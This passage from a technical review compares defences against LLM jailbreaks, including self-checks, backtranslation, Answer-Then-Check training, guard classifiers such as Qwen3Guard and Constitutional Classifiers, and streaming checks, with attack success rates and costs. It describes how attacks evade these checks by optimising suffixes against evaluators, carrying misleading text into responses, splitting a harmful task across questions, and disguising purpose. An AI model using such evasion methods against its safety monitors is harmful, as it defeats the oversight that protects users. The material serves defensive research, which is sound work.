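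The table compares the method with a self-check in which the model rates how harmful its response to the request is. It gives attack success rates for PAIR on 50 AdvBench requests, first with prompts prepared against the undefended model and then with PAIR running against the defended system.

| PAIR prepared against | Model | No defence | Self-rating | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 34% | 12% |
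| | Llama 2 13B | 36% | 18% | 2% |
| | Vicuna 13B | 92% | 68% | 6% |
| Defended system | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 54% | 24% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 36% | 32% | 6% |
| | Vicuna 13B | 92% | 94% | 44% |

Once PAIR could respond to the defence, self-rating gave almost no protection. Wang and colleagues note that self-rating's prompt and threshold needed more work, so a better-tuned version might have done better. Backtranslation also became less effective, especially on Vicuna, but it still more than halved PAIR's success on every model. GCG and AutoDAN were not adapted to the defence. Only responses rated 10 out of 10 for harm counted as successful attacks, so these figures exclude partly harmful answers.

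The effect on harmless requests is less clear. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.80 to 6.34, or to 6.11 without the probability test in step 3. But MT-Bench has few requests that look dangerous, and searching for the most harmful reading would do the most damage on those. For instance, an explanation of how library-card barcodes work could easily lead the second model to guess that the user wanted to forge one.

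### Revising the response

Sometimes there is a better replacement for a harmful response than a refusal. In *Break the Breakout*, Kim and Cho (2025) have the model criticise its response, then instruct it to rewrite the response, explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. The cycle can repeat until the response is safe or a limit is reached.

They applied this to two models with little safety training, Zephyr and Starling, using 619 jailbreak prompts and 2,623 responses per model. The table gives attack success rates. For the last column, they also reformatted the original request and response as JSON, a structured data format.

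| Model | No defence | ICD | Self-Reminder | One revision | One revision, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 79.7% | 63.3% | 64.4% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Starling | 74.1% | 55.0% | 48.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

These figures overstate how well revision works. A separate classifier, which Kim and Cho call the cost model, decides which responses need revising, and the same classifier then measures attack success. Any harmful response that it misses goes unrevised and also counts as safe. Replacing every flagged response with a stock refusal would have brought the measured attack success rate close to zero, so 5.3% is the rate at which rewriting failed. The model that wrote the responses never had to detect harm, because the prompt for its criticism already described the conversation as harmful.

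The results are still useful evidence that a model with little safety training can repair a response once something else has found the problem. The quality of the repaired answers is less clear. An automatic scorer rated Zephyr's repaired answers slightly above the answers that were initially safe, and Starling's slightly below. Three human raters barely agreed, and Kim and Cho did not test harmless requests.

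### Reading the request, the response or both

A checker that reads the request has more context, but it also reads the attacker's text. Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested an evaluator model on the request alone, the response alone, and both together. They used 100 AdvBench requests with GCG suffixes and counted any response without refusal phrases as harmful.

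Without an evaluator, the suffixes succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna and 45% on Llama 2. Adding an evaluator cut success to nearly zero in all three arrangements. This was true even when the same model responded and evaluated, so a suffix that makes Vicuna comply does not, by itself, stop it from recognising harm.

But the prompt check may have been reacting partly to the suffix. The open models used as evaluators flagged at most 2% of ordinary harmless requests, but they flagged every harmless request that carried a suffix optimised to attack Vicuna. GPT-4 flagged 68% of the harmless requests with the suffix. Evaluators that read only the response do not normally see the suffix, so they have to judge the response by its content.

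Brown and colleagues then attacked the evaluator as well. When the evaluator read the request, they optimised suffixes against both the writer and the evaluator. When it read the response, they also got the writer to carry misleading text into its answer. The table shows the highest success rate they reached with Vicuna in both roles.

| What the evaluator reads | Attack on the writer only | Attack on writer and evaluator |
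|---|---|---|
| Request | 0% | 59% |
| Response | 0% | 67% |
| Both | 3% | 49% |

When the evaluator read only the response, it stopped none of the harmful answers here, even though the attacker's lack of direct control over the response had seemed to be an advantage of checking outputs. When it also read the request, the same kind of attack succeeded only 21% of the time, and the 49% came from an optimised suffix. GPT-4 was a stronger evaluator, and no attack succeeded against it more than 10% of the time when it read both the request and the response.

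Brown and colleagues correctly emphasise that even these attacks did worse than attacks on undefended Vicuna, but they also describe their attacks as baseline demonstrations, not the strongest possible. The study covers only English suffix attacks, so it doesn't show how the three arrangements compare against an attack such as PAIR.

### Training the model to check a planned answer

The self-checks so far use a model as it comes. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, train one to do the checking, in a method they call Answer-Then-Check. Before replying, the model does two things that the user normally does not see:

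- It summarises the answer it would give, in one to five sentences, even if that answer would be harmful.
- It compares the summary with written safety rules and decides whether it may answer.

The model then writes a full answer or a refusal. For requests about self-harm, it learns to give a supportive reply instead of a blunt refusal.

The training set has about 80,000 examples. Aligned models will not usually write harmful answers, so Cao and colleagues generated them with a model without safety training and had another model summarise them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the examples, and in a second version used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for safe summaries and safe answers. They tested on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection.

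| Measure | Original Llama | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success, Llama Guard as judge | 49.9% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| PAIR run live, Llama Guard as judge | 73.8% | 30.4% | 3.2% |
| PAIR run live, HarmBench classifier as judge | 41.9% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 6.4% | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The average covers seven attacks and the plain requests. Attack success and over-refusal fell together, which is unusual and is the best evidence that training can make a self-check more discriminating. Llama Guard supplied part of the reward for the second version, so its scores for that version could be too generous, but the HarmBench classifier also found very few successful attacks.

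However, checking may not fully explain that version's results. Reinforcement learning made almost every summary harmless, so there was little for the check to catch. The model may have become better at refusing before it drafted anything harmful.

Cao and colleagues argue that prompting a model to check itself is not enough. They told two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, to consider safety before answering. PAIR prompts prepared against GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 30% and 25% of requests, compared with 10% on the fine-tuned Llama. But the instructions were to examine the user's request, not a planned answer, so this doesn't test Answer-Then-Check without training.

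A more informative comparison is between two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on 262,000 ordinary safety examples and the other on 63,000 examples in the Answer-Then-Check format, with requests from the same collection. The average attack success rate was 35% for the first and 25% for the second. Planning an answer before checking it therefore seems to help beyond the effect of extra safety training.

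#### How often the check misses a harmful plan

Cao and colleagues also counted how often the fine-tuned Llama wrote a harmful summary and then judged it safe. This happened on 2.40% of prompts on average, and on 7.99% (25 of 313 requests) with the PAIR prompts prepared against GPT-4o-mini. The two other attacks in this test produced five such misses in total, and plain harmful requests produced none.

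Both percentages are shares of all prompts, including those that led to a harmless summary, so the check's miss rate on harmful summaries must be higher. Another evaluator gave the summaries under PAIR an average harm score of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that means roughly a fifth were harmful, then 7.99% of all prompts amounts to more than a third of the harmful summaries. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different evaluators.

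### Why self-checks fail

#### Shared blind spots

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the check then misses it:

attack success rate = P(model complies) × P(check misses the response, given that the model complied)

How many attacks succeed depends on how often the check misses the harmful responses the model itself writes, and this can differ from how often it misses harmful text in general. Suppose a model complies with 20% of attacks and its check misses 10% of harmful text in general. If the check misses half of the model's own harmful responses, 10% of attacks succeed, rather than the 2% found by multiplying the first two figures.

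In PARDEN's experiments, Mistral 7B, which had little safety training, repeated harmful text as readily as harmless text. To catch 90% of its own harmful responses, it would have had to block every harmless one too. When Llama 2 repeated Mistral's responses instead, catching 90% of the harmful ones meant blocking 7.4% of the harmless ones. Using a different model as the checker can therefore help a lot, provided it has the safety training that the model that wrote the response lacks.

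#### Encoded output

If the user asks for an answer in cipher, a model giving a yes-or-no verdict on the response may be unable to read it. Backtranslation has the same difficulty, since the second model has to understand a response to guess what prompted it, and Wang and colleagues list ciphers among the attacks it may not handle.

PARDEN might do better by accident, because models copy gibberish poorly, as Zhang and colleagues noticed. An encoded response could therefore score below the threshold even if the model can't decode it. For the same reason, PARDEN would presumably also block some harmless but unusual text, such as a long serial number or a puzzle.

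#### Instructions carried into the checker

A language model receives its instructions and the text it must examine in the same prompt, and it can confuse the two. Kim and Cho found that in most failed revisions, the model correctly described what was wrong with a response but then followed the original jailbreak's instructions when rewriting it. Marking the request as data reduced these failures, which is why the JSON version did better.

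Leaving out the request removes the most direct route for such instructions, but Brown and colleagues' attack shows that the response can also contain misleading text. Answer-Then-Check can also be disrupted because the model writes the summary, the check and the final answer in one continuous output. When Cao and colleagues tried to disrupt that format, the success rate of the transferred PAIR prompts rose from 10% to 22%. They suggest rejecting user prompts that contain the markers used to separate the parts.

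#### Harm that depends on missing context

Some responses are harmful only because of how the user will use them. Zhang and colleagues found that many of PARDEN's misses were of this kind. One example is a fake product review, since nothing in the text shows that the writer never owned the product. They question whether such misses should count as failures, since the user could have lied about the purpose and obtained the same text.

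Showing the checker the request helps if the request reveals the purpose, but a good disguise hides the purpose in the request as well as the response. In one example from Cao and colleagues, a question about making a weapon deadlier became a survival story about improving a "container". The planned answer also mentioned only a container and defence. They say that even a person might judge it safe from the disguised request and the summary.

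A conversation can also hide the purpose by dividing the task among several harmless-looking questions. One answer might explain what card stock libraries use, another how to print a barcode, and a third how libraries number their members. If the model checks each answer separately, it could approve all three, even though together they explain how to forge a library card.

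## Separate classifiers that read the response

A model that checks its own response tends to miss the same things it missed when writing it. A separate guard model is less likely to do so. Its developers can train it on thousands of jailbreaks without changing how the protected model behaves, and the operator can replace the guard when a better one appears.

### From a text to a decision

Most current guard models are language models. The operator's software puts the request and the response into a template with instructions for judging them, and the guard computes a probability for each possible label. The probability of the harmful label is the harm score, *s*. The operator picks a threshold, *t*, and the software blocks the response if *s* ≥ *t*.

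Alibaba's Qwen Team introduced a family of open guard models in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), with versions of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The generative version writes its verdict as text. It labels the response safe, controversial or unsafe, names the kind of harm, and notes whether the response is a refusal. The streaming version has a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into three numbers, one for each label. The softmax function then converts these numbers, *z*₁ to *z*₃, into probabilities:

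P(label *i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + e^(*z*₃))

Suppose a model has explained how to forge a library card, and the guard's logits are 1.0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial and 2.0 for unsafe. The probabilities are 23%, 14% and 63%. A threshold of 50% on the unsafe label blocks the response, and a threshold of 70% releases it. An operator who also wants to block controversial text could add the controversial and unsafe probabilities. The sum is 77%, which blocks the response at either threshold. Qwen3Guard has a simpler setting, with a strict mode that treats the controversial label as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe.

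Since a lower threshold also blocks more harmless responses, developers often first decide how many harmless conversations they are willing to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds for a prompt check and a response check, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within certain limits on false alarms. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

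### How a policy and training data define harm

The threshold sets the confidence required to classify a response as harmful, but the guard's written policy and training data determine what counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard's policy lists eight kinds of harm for responses: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political misinformation and copyright violation. Instructions for forging a library card would presumably count as non-violent crime. The "unethical acts" category covers insults and stereotypes as well as extremism, so an operator who only wants to stop dangerous instructions may find the policy too broad.

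The Qwen Team trained the guard on 1.19 million labelled examples, 59% of them responses. The team used base models, which have had no safety training, to generate harmful text. They also paired harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones to keep the guard from treating a phrase such as "how to make" as a sign of harm.

People labelled only some of the data. For the rest, several larger Qwen models voted on each label, with a small human-labelled set as a reference. On a validation set, the result agreed with human labels at an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

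F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Qwen3Guard's idea of harm therefore comes largely from other Qwen models, and any blind spots they share could pass into the guard.

The controversial label also came from models. The team split the data in half and trained two guards on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Both then labelled the other half, and the texts on which they disagreed became "controversial". (The technical report contradicts itself about which mix makes a guard stricter, but the method only requires the two guards to differ.)

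A classifier's score depends heavily on the policy it applies, as the strict and loose modes show. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the largest Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scored higher in loose mode, at 81.3, than in strict mode, at 68.8. The two datasets' creators evidently disagreed about borderline prompts, so no single setting could match both sets of labels.

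The published averages for Qwen3Guard use whichever mode did better on each dataset, which an operator with one stream of traffic can't do. Using strict mode throughout lowers the average for prompts from 90.0 to 86.2, but for responses only from 83.9 to 83.6. This favours response checks, because it suggests that people agree more about whether an answer is harmful than about whether a question is. The team suggest that some dataset builders let borderline prompts through because they expect a safe answer, while others prefer to stop them early.

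The next table compares F1 scores on responses. All Qwen3Guard averages use strict mode, and the "reasoning" column gives results from the team's own test of text that includes a model's reasoning.

| Guard model | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | XSTest | Reasoning | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 84.5 | 45.2 | 89.8 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 83.3 | 42.5 | 88.9 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
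| ShieldGemma, 9B | 60.4 | 44.2 | 86.3 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86.3 | 64.2 | 94.7 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, generative | 87.2 | 70.5 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, streaming | 85.0 | 64.6 | 87.5 | 83.6 | 80.9 |

Llama Guard 4 scored below Llama Guard 3 on all four datasets shown, so a newer or larger guard is not always better. Llama Guard 3's scores range from 45.2 to 89.8, so a guard's score on one dataset is a poor predictor of its score on another. These scores come from fixed collections of text, not adaptive attacks.

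### The same guards on prompts and on responses

A guard that accepts both prompts and responses can be used to check either one. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested three guards in both positions, so the effect of position can be compared within the same guard. They tested the original Llama Guard, built on Llama 2 7B; WildGuard, which labels the prompt, the response and whether the response is a refusal; and GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When checking responses, the guards read the request as well as the answer.

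The nine attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, TAP and jailbreaks collected from the internet. Of the other five, LLM-Fuzzer mutates handwritten jailbreak templates, DrAttack splits a request into less suspicious parts, MultiJail translates harmful requests into Bengali, and ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread the attack over a conversation. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives the average success rate across all nine attacks.

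| Guard model | Llama-3-8B, prompt check | Llama-3-8B, response check | Vicuna-13B, prompt check | Vicuna-13B, response check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 23.7% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% | 19.2% |

The choice of guard mattered much more than whether it checked prompts or responses. Llama Guard barely helped Llama-3 in either case, while WildGuard and GuardReasoner blocked at least a third of the otherwise successful attacks. Those two did slightly better on prompts, which is surprising given the argument that a harmful response is harder to disguise than a harmful request.

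X-Teaming has a large effect on these averages. It uses several cooperating models to plan a conversation and revise it as the replies come in. Against Llama-3 it succeeded 91% of the time with no guard, and 95% or 96% of the time with each of the three response checks. The guards probably didn't cause the increase, because the attack ran afresh each time on only 100 requests, but they clearly didn't stop it. For the other eight attacks, the average success rate on Llama-3 falls from 15.2% with no guard to 5.9% with WildGuard's response check and 4.0% with GuardReasoner's.

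The similar averages also hide large differences between the two positions. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna for two of the attacks:

| Attack | No guard | WildGuard, prompt | WildGuard, response | GuardReasoner, prompt | GuardReasoner, response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 78% | 33% | 9% | 15% | 4% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 82% | 1% | 41% | 4% | 48% |

DrAttack fits the argument for checking responses, because it splits the request into pieces that a useful answer brings together. LLM-Fuzzer shows the opposite pattern. Its prompts are variations on known templates, which a prompt check may recognise whatever request they contain. The reason the response checks missed so many of the answers is less clear, and Wang, Ji and colleagues do not discuss it. Prompt checks and response checks fail on different attacks here, which is a good reason to use both.

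#### The share of attacks that pass the guard

Wang, Ji and colleagues report a second measure, the pass guardrail rate, on which response checks look much better. On Llama-3, the rate for Llama Guard was 70.4% when it checked prompts and 22.5% when it checked responses. The corresponding rates were 35.2% and 15.8% for WildGuard, and 28.0% and 14.1% for GuardReasoner.

The comparison is misleading because the measure is defined differently for prompt checks and response checks. For a prompt check, it is the share of attack prompts that the guard labels safe, including prompts that the model then refuses. For a response check, it is the share of attempts in which the guard misses a harmful response. This is the same as the attack success rate, and the two numbers are identical in every response-check result that Wang, Ji and colleagues report.

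Suppose an attacker sends 100 prompts to a system with a prompt check. The guard passes 70 of them, and the model refuses 47 of those and answers 23. The pass rate is 70% and the attack success rate is 23%. A response check that let the same 23 harmful answers through would have a pass rate of 23%, although the attacker would have gained just as much. Only the attack success rate therefore supports a fair comparison of prompt checks and response checks. Wang, Ji and colleagues nevertheless use the pass rate to rank GuardReasoner's response check first for detection, and they include it in an overall score for each guard.

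#### Delay, memory and false alarms

Most of the defences in the study added no more than half a second to ordinary requests. The same guard always took longer as a response check than as a prompt check, because it had to wait for the finished answer. A prompt check can save time during an attack by stopping the model before it writes anything. GuardReasoner was slow in both roles because it reasons before each verdict. According to the study's text, its prompt check was the slowest defence, but in the scores behind the overall ranking, its response check had the longest delay.

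Memory use varied by guard but hardly changed with the guard's position, as one would expect when the same model is used in both positions. Of the three guards, GuardReasoner needed the most memory and Llama Guard the least.

Response checks raised fewer false alarms than prompt checks. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, WildGuard flagged more than 10% of requests when it checked prompts and fewer than 5% when it checked responses. Wang, Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra context in the response. For example, a question about how forgers copy library cards may look suspicious on its own, but not alongside an answer about spotting fakes. The lower false alarm rate may partly offset the slightly higher attack success rates with response checks.

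The guards were also tested on 203 prompt injections, which are texts containing instructions meant to take over a language model. None made a guard abandon its task and produce unrelated output, so these guards were less easily diverted than some self-checks. But the injections came from a public dataset and weren't written for these guards. The guards were also only moderately good at flagging the injections as attacks.

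### Checking a response as the model writes it

Chat services usually show an answer as the model produces it. *PGuard* (2026) points out that a check on the finished text can't take back what the user has already read. The operator can hide the whole answer until the check is complete, or run the check during generation and stop the model early.

Checking a response earlier gives the guard less context. A response that begins "You will need card stock and a printer" could be instructions for a craft project or for forging library cards. *SentGuard* (2026) treats the problem as a choice of when to call the guard. Calling it after every token allows the fastest reaction but often makes it judge half a sentence, while calling it once at the end gives it the full context too late to intervene. SentGuard calls it after each sentence. The guard checks the text so far while the protected model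 writes the next sentence, and the user sees only sentences that have passed, slightly after the model writes them.

A guard can also try to forecast where a response is heading, as in *Predict, Don't React* (2026). This lets it stop a harmful response earlier, but it may penalise a harmless opening because similar openings have often led to harm.

#### Scoring every token with Qwen3Guard

The Qwen Team had to deal with this problem when they trained the streaming version of their guard. It scores every token, so it needed training labels for every token, while the existing labels covered whole responses. For each harmful response, they looked for the point at which it became harmful:

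1. They cut the response off after a given token and had several language models continue it.
2. The generative guard judged the completed versions. The token became a candidate if at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial.
3. A larger model then judged the text up to that token alone, without guessing what might follow.
4. The first token to meet both conditions marked the start of the harm. Every later token received the label of the whole response.

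The third step is there because a model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way, and the opening shouldn't take the blame.

In use, the streaming guard flags a response only after two consecutive tokens score as unsafe or controversial. This rule matters because a long answer gives the guard hundreds of chances to make a mistake. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, a harmless 500-token answer would trigger at least one alarm 39% of the time, but two in a row only about 0.05% of the time. In practice, errors on neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be independent, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

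The version of Qwen3Guard that judges partial text scored two or three F1 points lower than the generative version. To measure how quickly it flags harm, people marked the first harmful sentence in 813 responses. The guard's first flag fell in that sentence in about 86% of cases. When the text included a model's reasoning, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens only about 67% of the time. Since 128 tokens is roughly a paragraph, an operator who shows text immediately would sometimes release a good part of the harmful answer before the guard flagged it.

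A guard built for finished text can also run during generation, but it may have to reread all the text so far at each check. If it rereads a 640-token answer every 32 tokens, it processes 32 + 64 + … + 640 = 6,720 tokens, more than ten times as many as the streaming version, which processes each token once.

#### MetaDefense

*PGuard* distinguishes external guards, which are separate models, from native guards, which use signals from the protected model itself. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) is a native defence for companies that let customers fine-tune a model. A customer can undo the model's safety training by including harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, so the company first trains the model to judge requests and partial responses, in the hope that this ability will survive fine-tuning.

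Before answering, the model reads the request followed by a short question about whether it is harmful. The software compares the probabilities of the words "harmful" and "harmless" as the next word, and refuses if "harmful" is more likely. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and the software repeats the test on the partial response at intervals. The number of tokens before the next test is

*k* = γ × P("harmless"),

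where Jiang and Pan suggest setting γ to 32. If the model is 95% sure that the text is harmless, it writes about 30 more tokens. At 55%, it writes about 18. The adjustment is quite limited, because generation continues only while "harmless" is the more likely word. If those two words take up nearly all the probability, *k* always lies between 16 and 32.

To test the method, Jiang and Pan fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. They then sent harmful requests directly and in three disguises that the safety training had not covered. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three fine-tuning tasks.

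| Defence | Direct request | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 38.8% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 60.2% |
| Request check only | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Partial-response check only | 25.1% | 10.4% | 32.8% | 26.6% |
| Both checks | 1.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% | 4.1% |

The checks during generation were much weaker than the request check and added little to it. This may be partly because the system, when it detects harm, adds a safety message to the partial response and returns both, so the user keeps whatever the model has already written. The judge may have counted some of these fragments as successful attacks. The disguises were also fixed templates, which tend to be easier for a request check to catch. An attack that rewrites its prompts in response to failures might have got past the request check more often, leaving more for the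 later checks to catch.

MetaDefense needed 26.3 GB of memory, half as much as the systems with a separate guard. Its checks added little time when it answered a school maths problem (3.67 seconds, compared with 3.62 for the model with ordinary safety training), because they reused most of the computation done to write the answer. On harmful requests it took 0.56 seconds, compared with 4.77 for that model, since it usually refused before writing anything. Unlike most guards, though, it requires retraining the protected model.

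### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most heavily tested guards with published results. They cover only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower range of harm than Qwen3Guard covers. Sharma and colleagues aimed mainly to prevent universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in such a field. They reason that building a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker who fails at some of them gains much less. For example, someone who needs detailed answers on ten independent steps, with a 60% chance of getting each, will get all ten only 0.6% of the time.

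The "constitution" is a written list of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each topic, and Sharma and colleagues varied them by translating, paraphrasing and adding known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new training data.

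The 2025 system had one classifier that read the prompt and another that read only the response. After each token, the second classifier estimated the probability that the complete response would be harmful, and generation stopped as soon as this estimate passed the threshold. Because a stop is final, the later part of training used the highest estimate so far instead of the latest one. This trained the classifier to raise its estimate only at high confidence, since a later, lower estimate could not undo a high one.

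#### Results of the 2025 system

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got it to answer ten test questions. About 183 people actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks, with a central estimate of 4,720. None of the 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to show this at first, but the result came from an error in the software around the classifiers.

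However, the prototype was bound to be hard to get past, because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A system that refused this much would be almost unusable.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, covering only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. In automated tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. With a constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the same methods gave a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%. The human attackers never targeted the practical version, so the evidence from their thousands of hours of attacks and that of low refusal rates come from different systems.

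On a sample of prompts from the human attackers, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the aligned model alone. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the response classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The response classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier.

#### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and response together while the model is still writing, so that it can catch harm that depends on the request. The exchange classifier was harder to defeat but took 50% more compute to run than the paper's version of the older system, because a larger model had to read every response.

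They reduced the computation needed by adding a linear probe as a first stage. The probe takes the activations that the protected model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. For a protected model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters. The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token does not trigger it.

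The probe watches every conversation and passes on the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The final score combines the two:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block anything by itself. The combination also detected more jailbreaks than either part alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe detects different signs of harm.

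The probe also has to learn from labels for whole conversations, even though many harmful conversations begin innocently. If half the conversations with a certain opening turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. Training then penalized the probe only lightly for giving low scores to the innocent openings of harmful conversations, but still penalized it heavily for confident false alarms.

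The next table compares four systems, with compute measured relative to the researchers' version of the 2025 design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
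| 2025 design | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the older guard's compute, not the protected model's. If the older guard added about 23.7% to the protected model's compute, as in the 2025 paper, the new one would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two versions of the older design used different classifiers.

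The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design may account for less of the improvement than that comparison suggests.

Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The same number of attempts would have found three or four serious vulnerabilities at the older design's rate, so chance could explain much of the difference. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between trials. The evidence that the final system costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure.

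Later testing did produce universal jailbreaks against the 2025 design and both intermediate systems.

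## Computing cost, delay and harmless requests refused

ICD makes every prompt longer. A response check adds a second round of computation after the answer and may keep the user waiting until it finishes. Both can also cause harmless requests to be refused.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a request has *n* tokens and the response has *m*. The model reads *r* tokens per second and writes *w* tokens per second. An undefended call then takes

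*n*/*r* + *m*/*w* seconds.

ICD puts *k* demonstrations of *L* tokens each in front of the request, which adds *kL*/*r* seconds. A response check reads the request and the response and then writes a verdict of *v* tokens, which adds

(*n* + *m*)/*r* + *v*/*w* seconds.

If a guard model does the checking, *r* and *w* are the guard's speeds. A small guard is faster than the model it protects, but unlike a self-check, it needs a second set of parameters, which stay in memory however few requests arrive.

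### Why reading costs less than writing

A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, whether it is reading or writing. Writing is slower because the processor can't handle as many tokens at once. The whole prompt is there from the start, so the processor works on hundreds of tokens together, and reading a 300-token prompt can take a single fetch of the parameters from memory. Each token of the response depends on the one before, so the model has to run again and fetch all the parameters for every token. For a model with 7 billion parameters of two bytes each, that means moving 14 GB per token. Operators narrow the gap, but don't close it, by writing responses for many users at once so that they share each fetch.

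*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences and found that delay and energy use rose with the number of tokens written. SmoothLLM, which has the model answer several altered copies of each request, increased both the most, by more than 400% on Llama-3.1-8B. Llama Guard mainly added tokens to read, because its instructions are long. The study didn't time reading and writing separately, so it is only indirect evidence that writing tokens accounts for the added delay.

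### Reusing a fixed opening

As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. These results depend only on the token itself and the text before it. If every prompt opens with the same system prompt and demonstrations, the results for that opening are identical for every user, so the operator can compute them once and reuse them, which is called prompt caching. With caching, ICD's demonstrations add very little time to each request, though the stored results take up some memory. The opening has to match exactly, so putting the date at the top of the system prompt would force the model to reprocess everything after it every day.

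SafeEnd can't benefit in the same way, because its example comes after the user's text, which changes with each request, so the model must process the example afresh each time. The example is short, and Chen's team measured only about 0.05 seconds of extra delay. In long conversations, the example also has to move to the new end of the prompt at every turn. The stored results for the previous answer were computed with the example before it, so strictly the model should reprocess that answer too.

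Caching also helps a guard that checks a response in chunks, where rereading earlier text takes the most computation. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) avoids this rereading with a monitor that processes one new token at a time, as Qwen3Guard's streaming version does. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a guard that caches its results for the conversation so far and reads only the latest batch of tokens.

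### One request, timed

This example uses a 300-token request, a 500-token response and two 60-token demonstrations. The model writes 50 tokens per second. We assume that it reads 5,000 tokens per second, that the checker reads and writes at the same speeds, and that a verdict is five tokens long.

Without a defence, the model takes 0.06 seconds to read the request and 10 seconds to write the response, and the user sees the first word almost at once. ICD adds 120 tokens to the input, which take 0.024 seconds to read even without caching. A check on the finished response can't start until all 500 tokens are written. It then takes 0.16 seconds to read its input and 0.1 seconds to produce a verdict.

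| Arrangement | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written | First visible word | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 0.1 s | 10.1 s |
| ICD, no caching | 120 | 0 | 0.1 s | 10.1 s |
| Check on the finished response | 800 | 5 | 10.3 s | 10.3 s |
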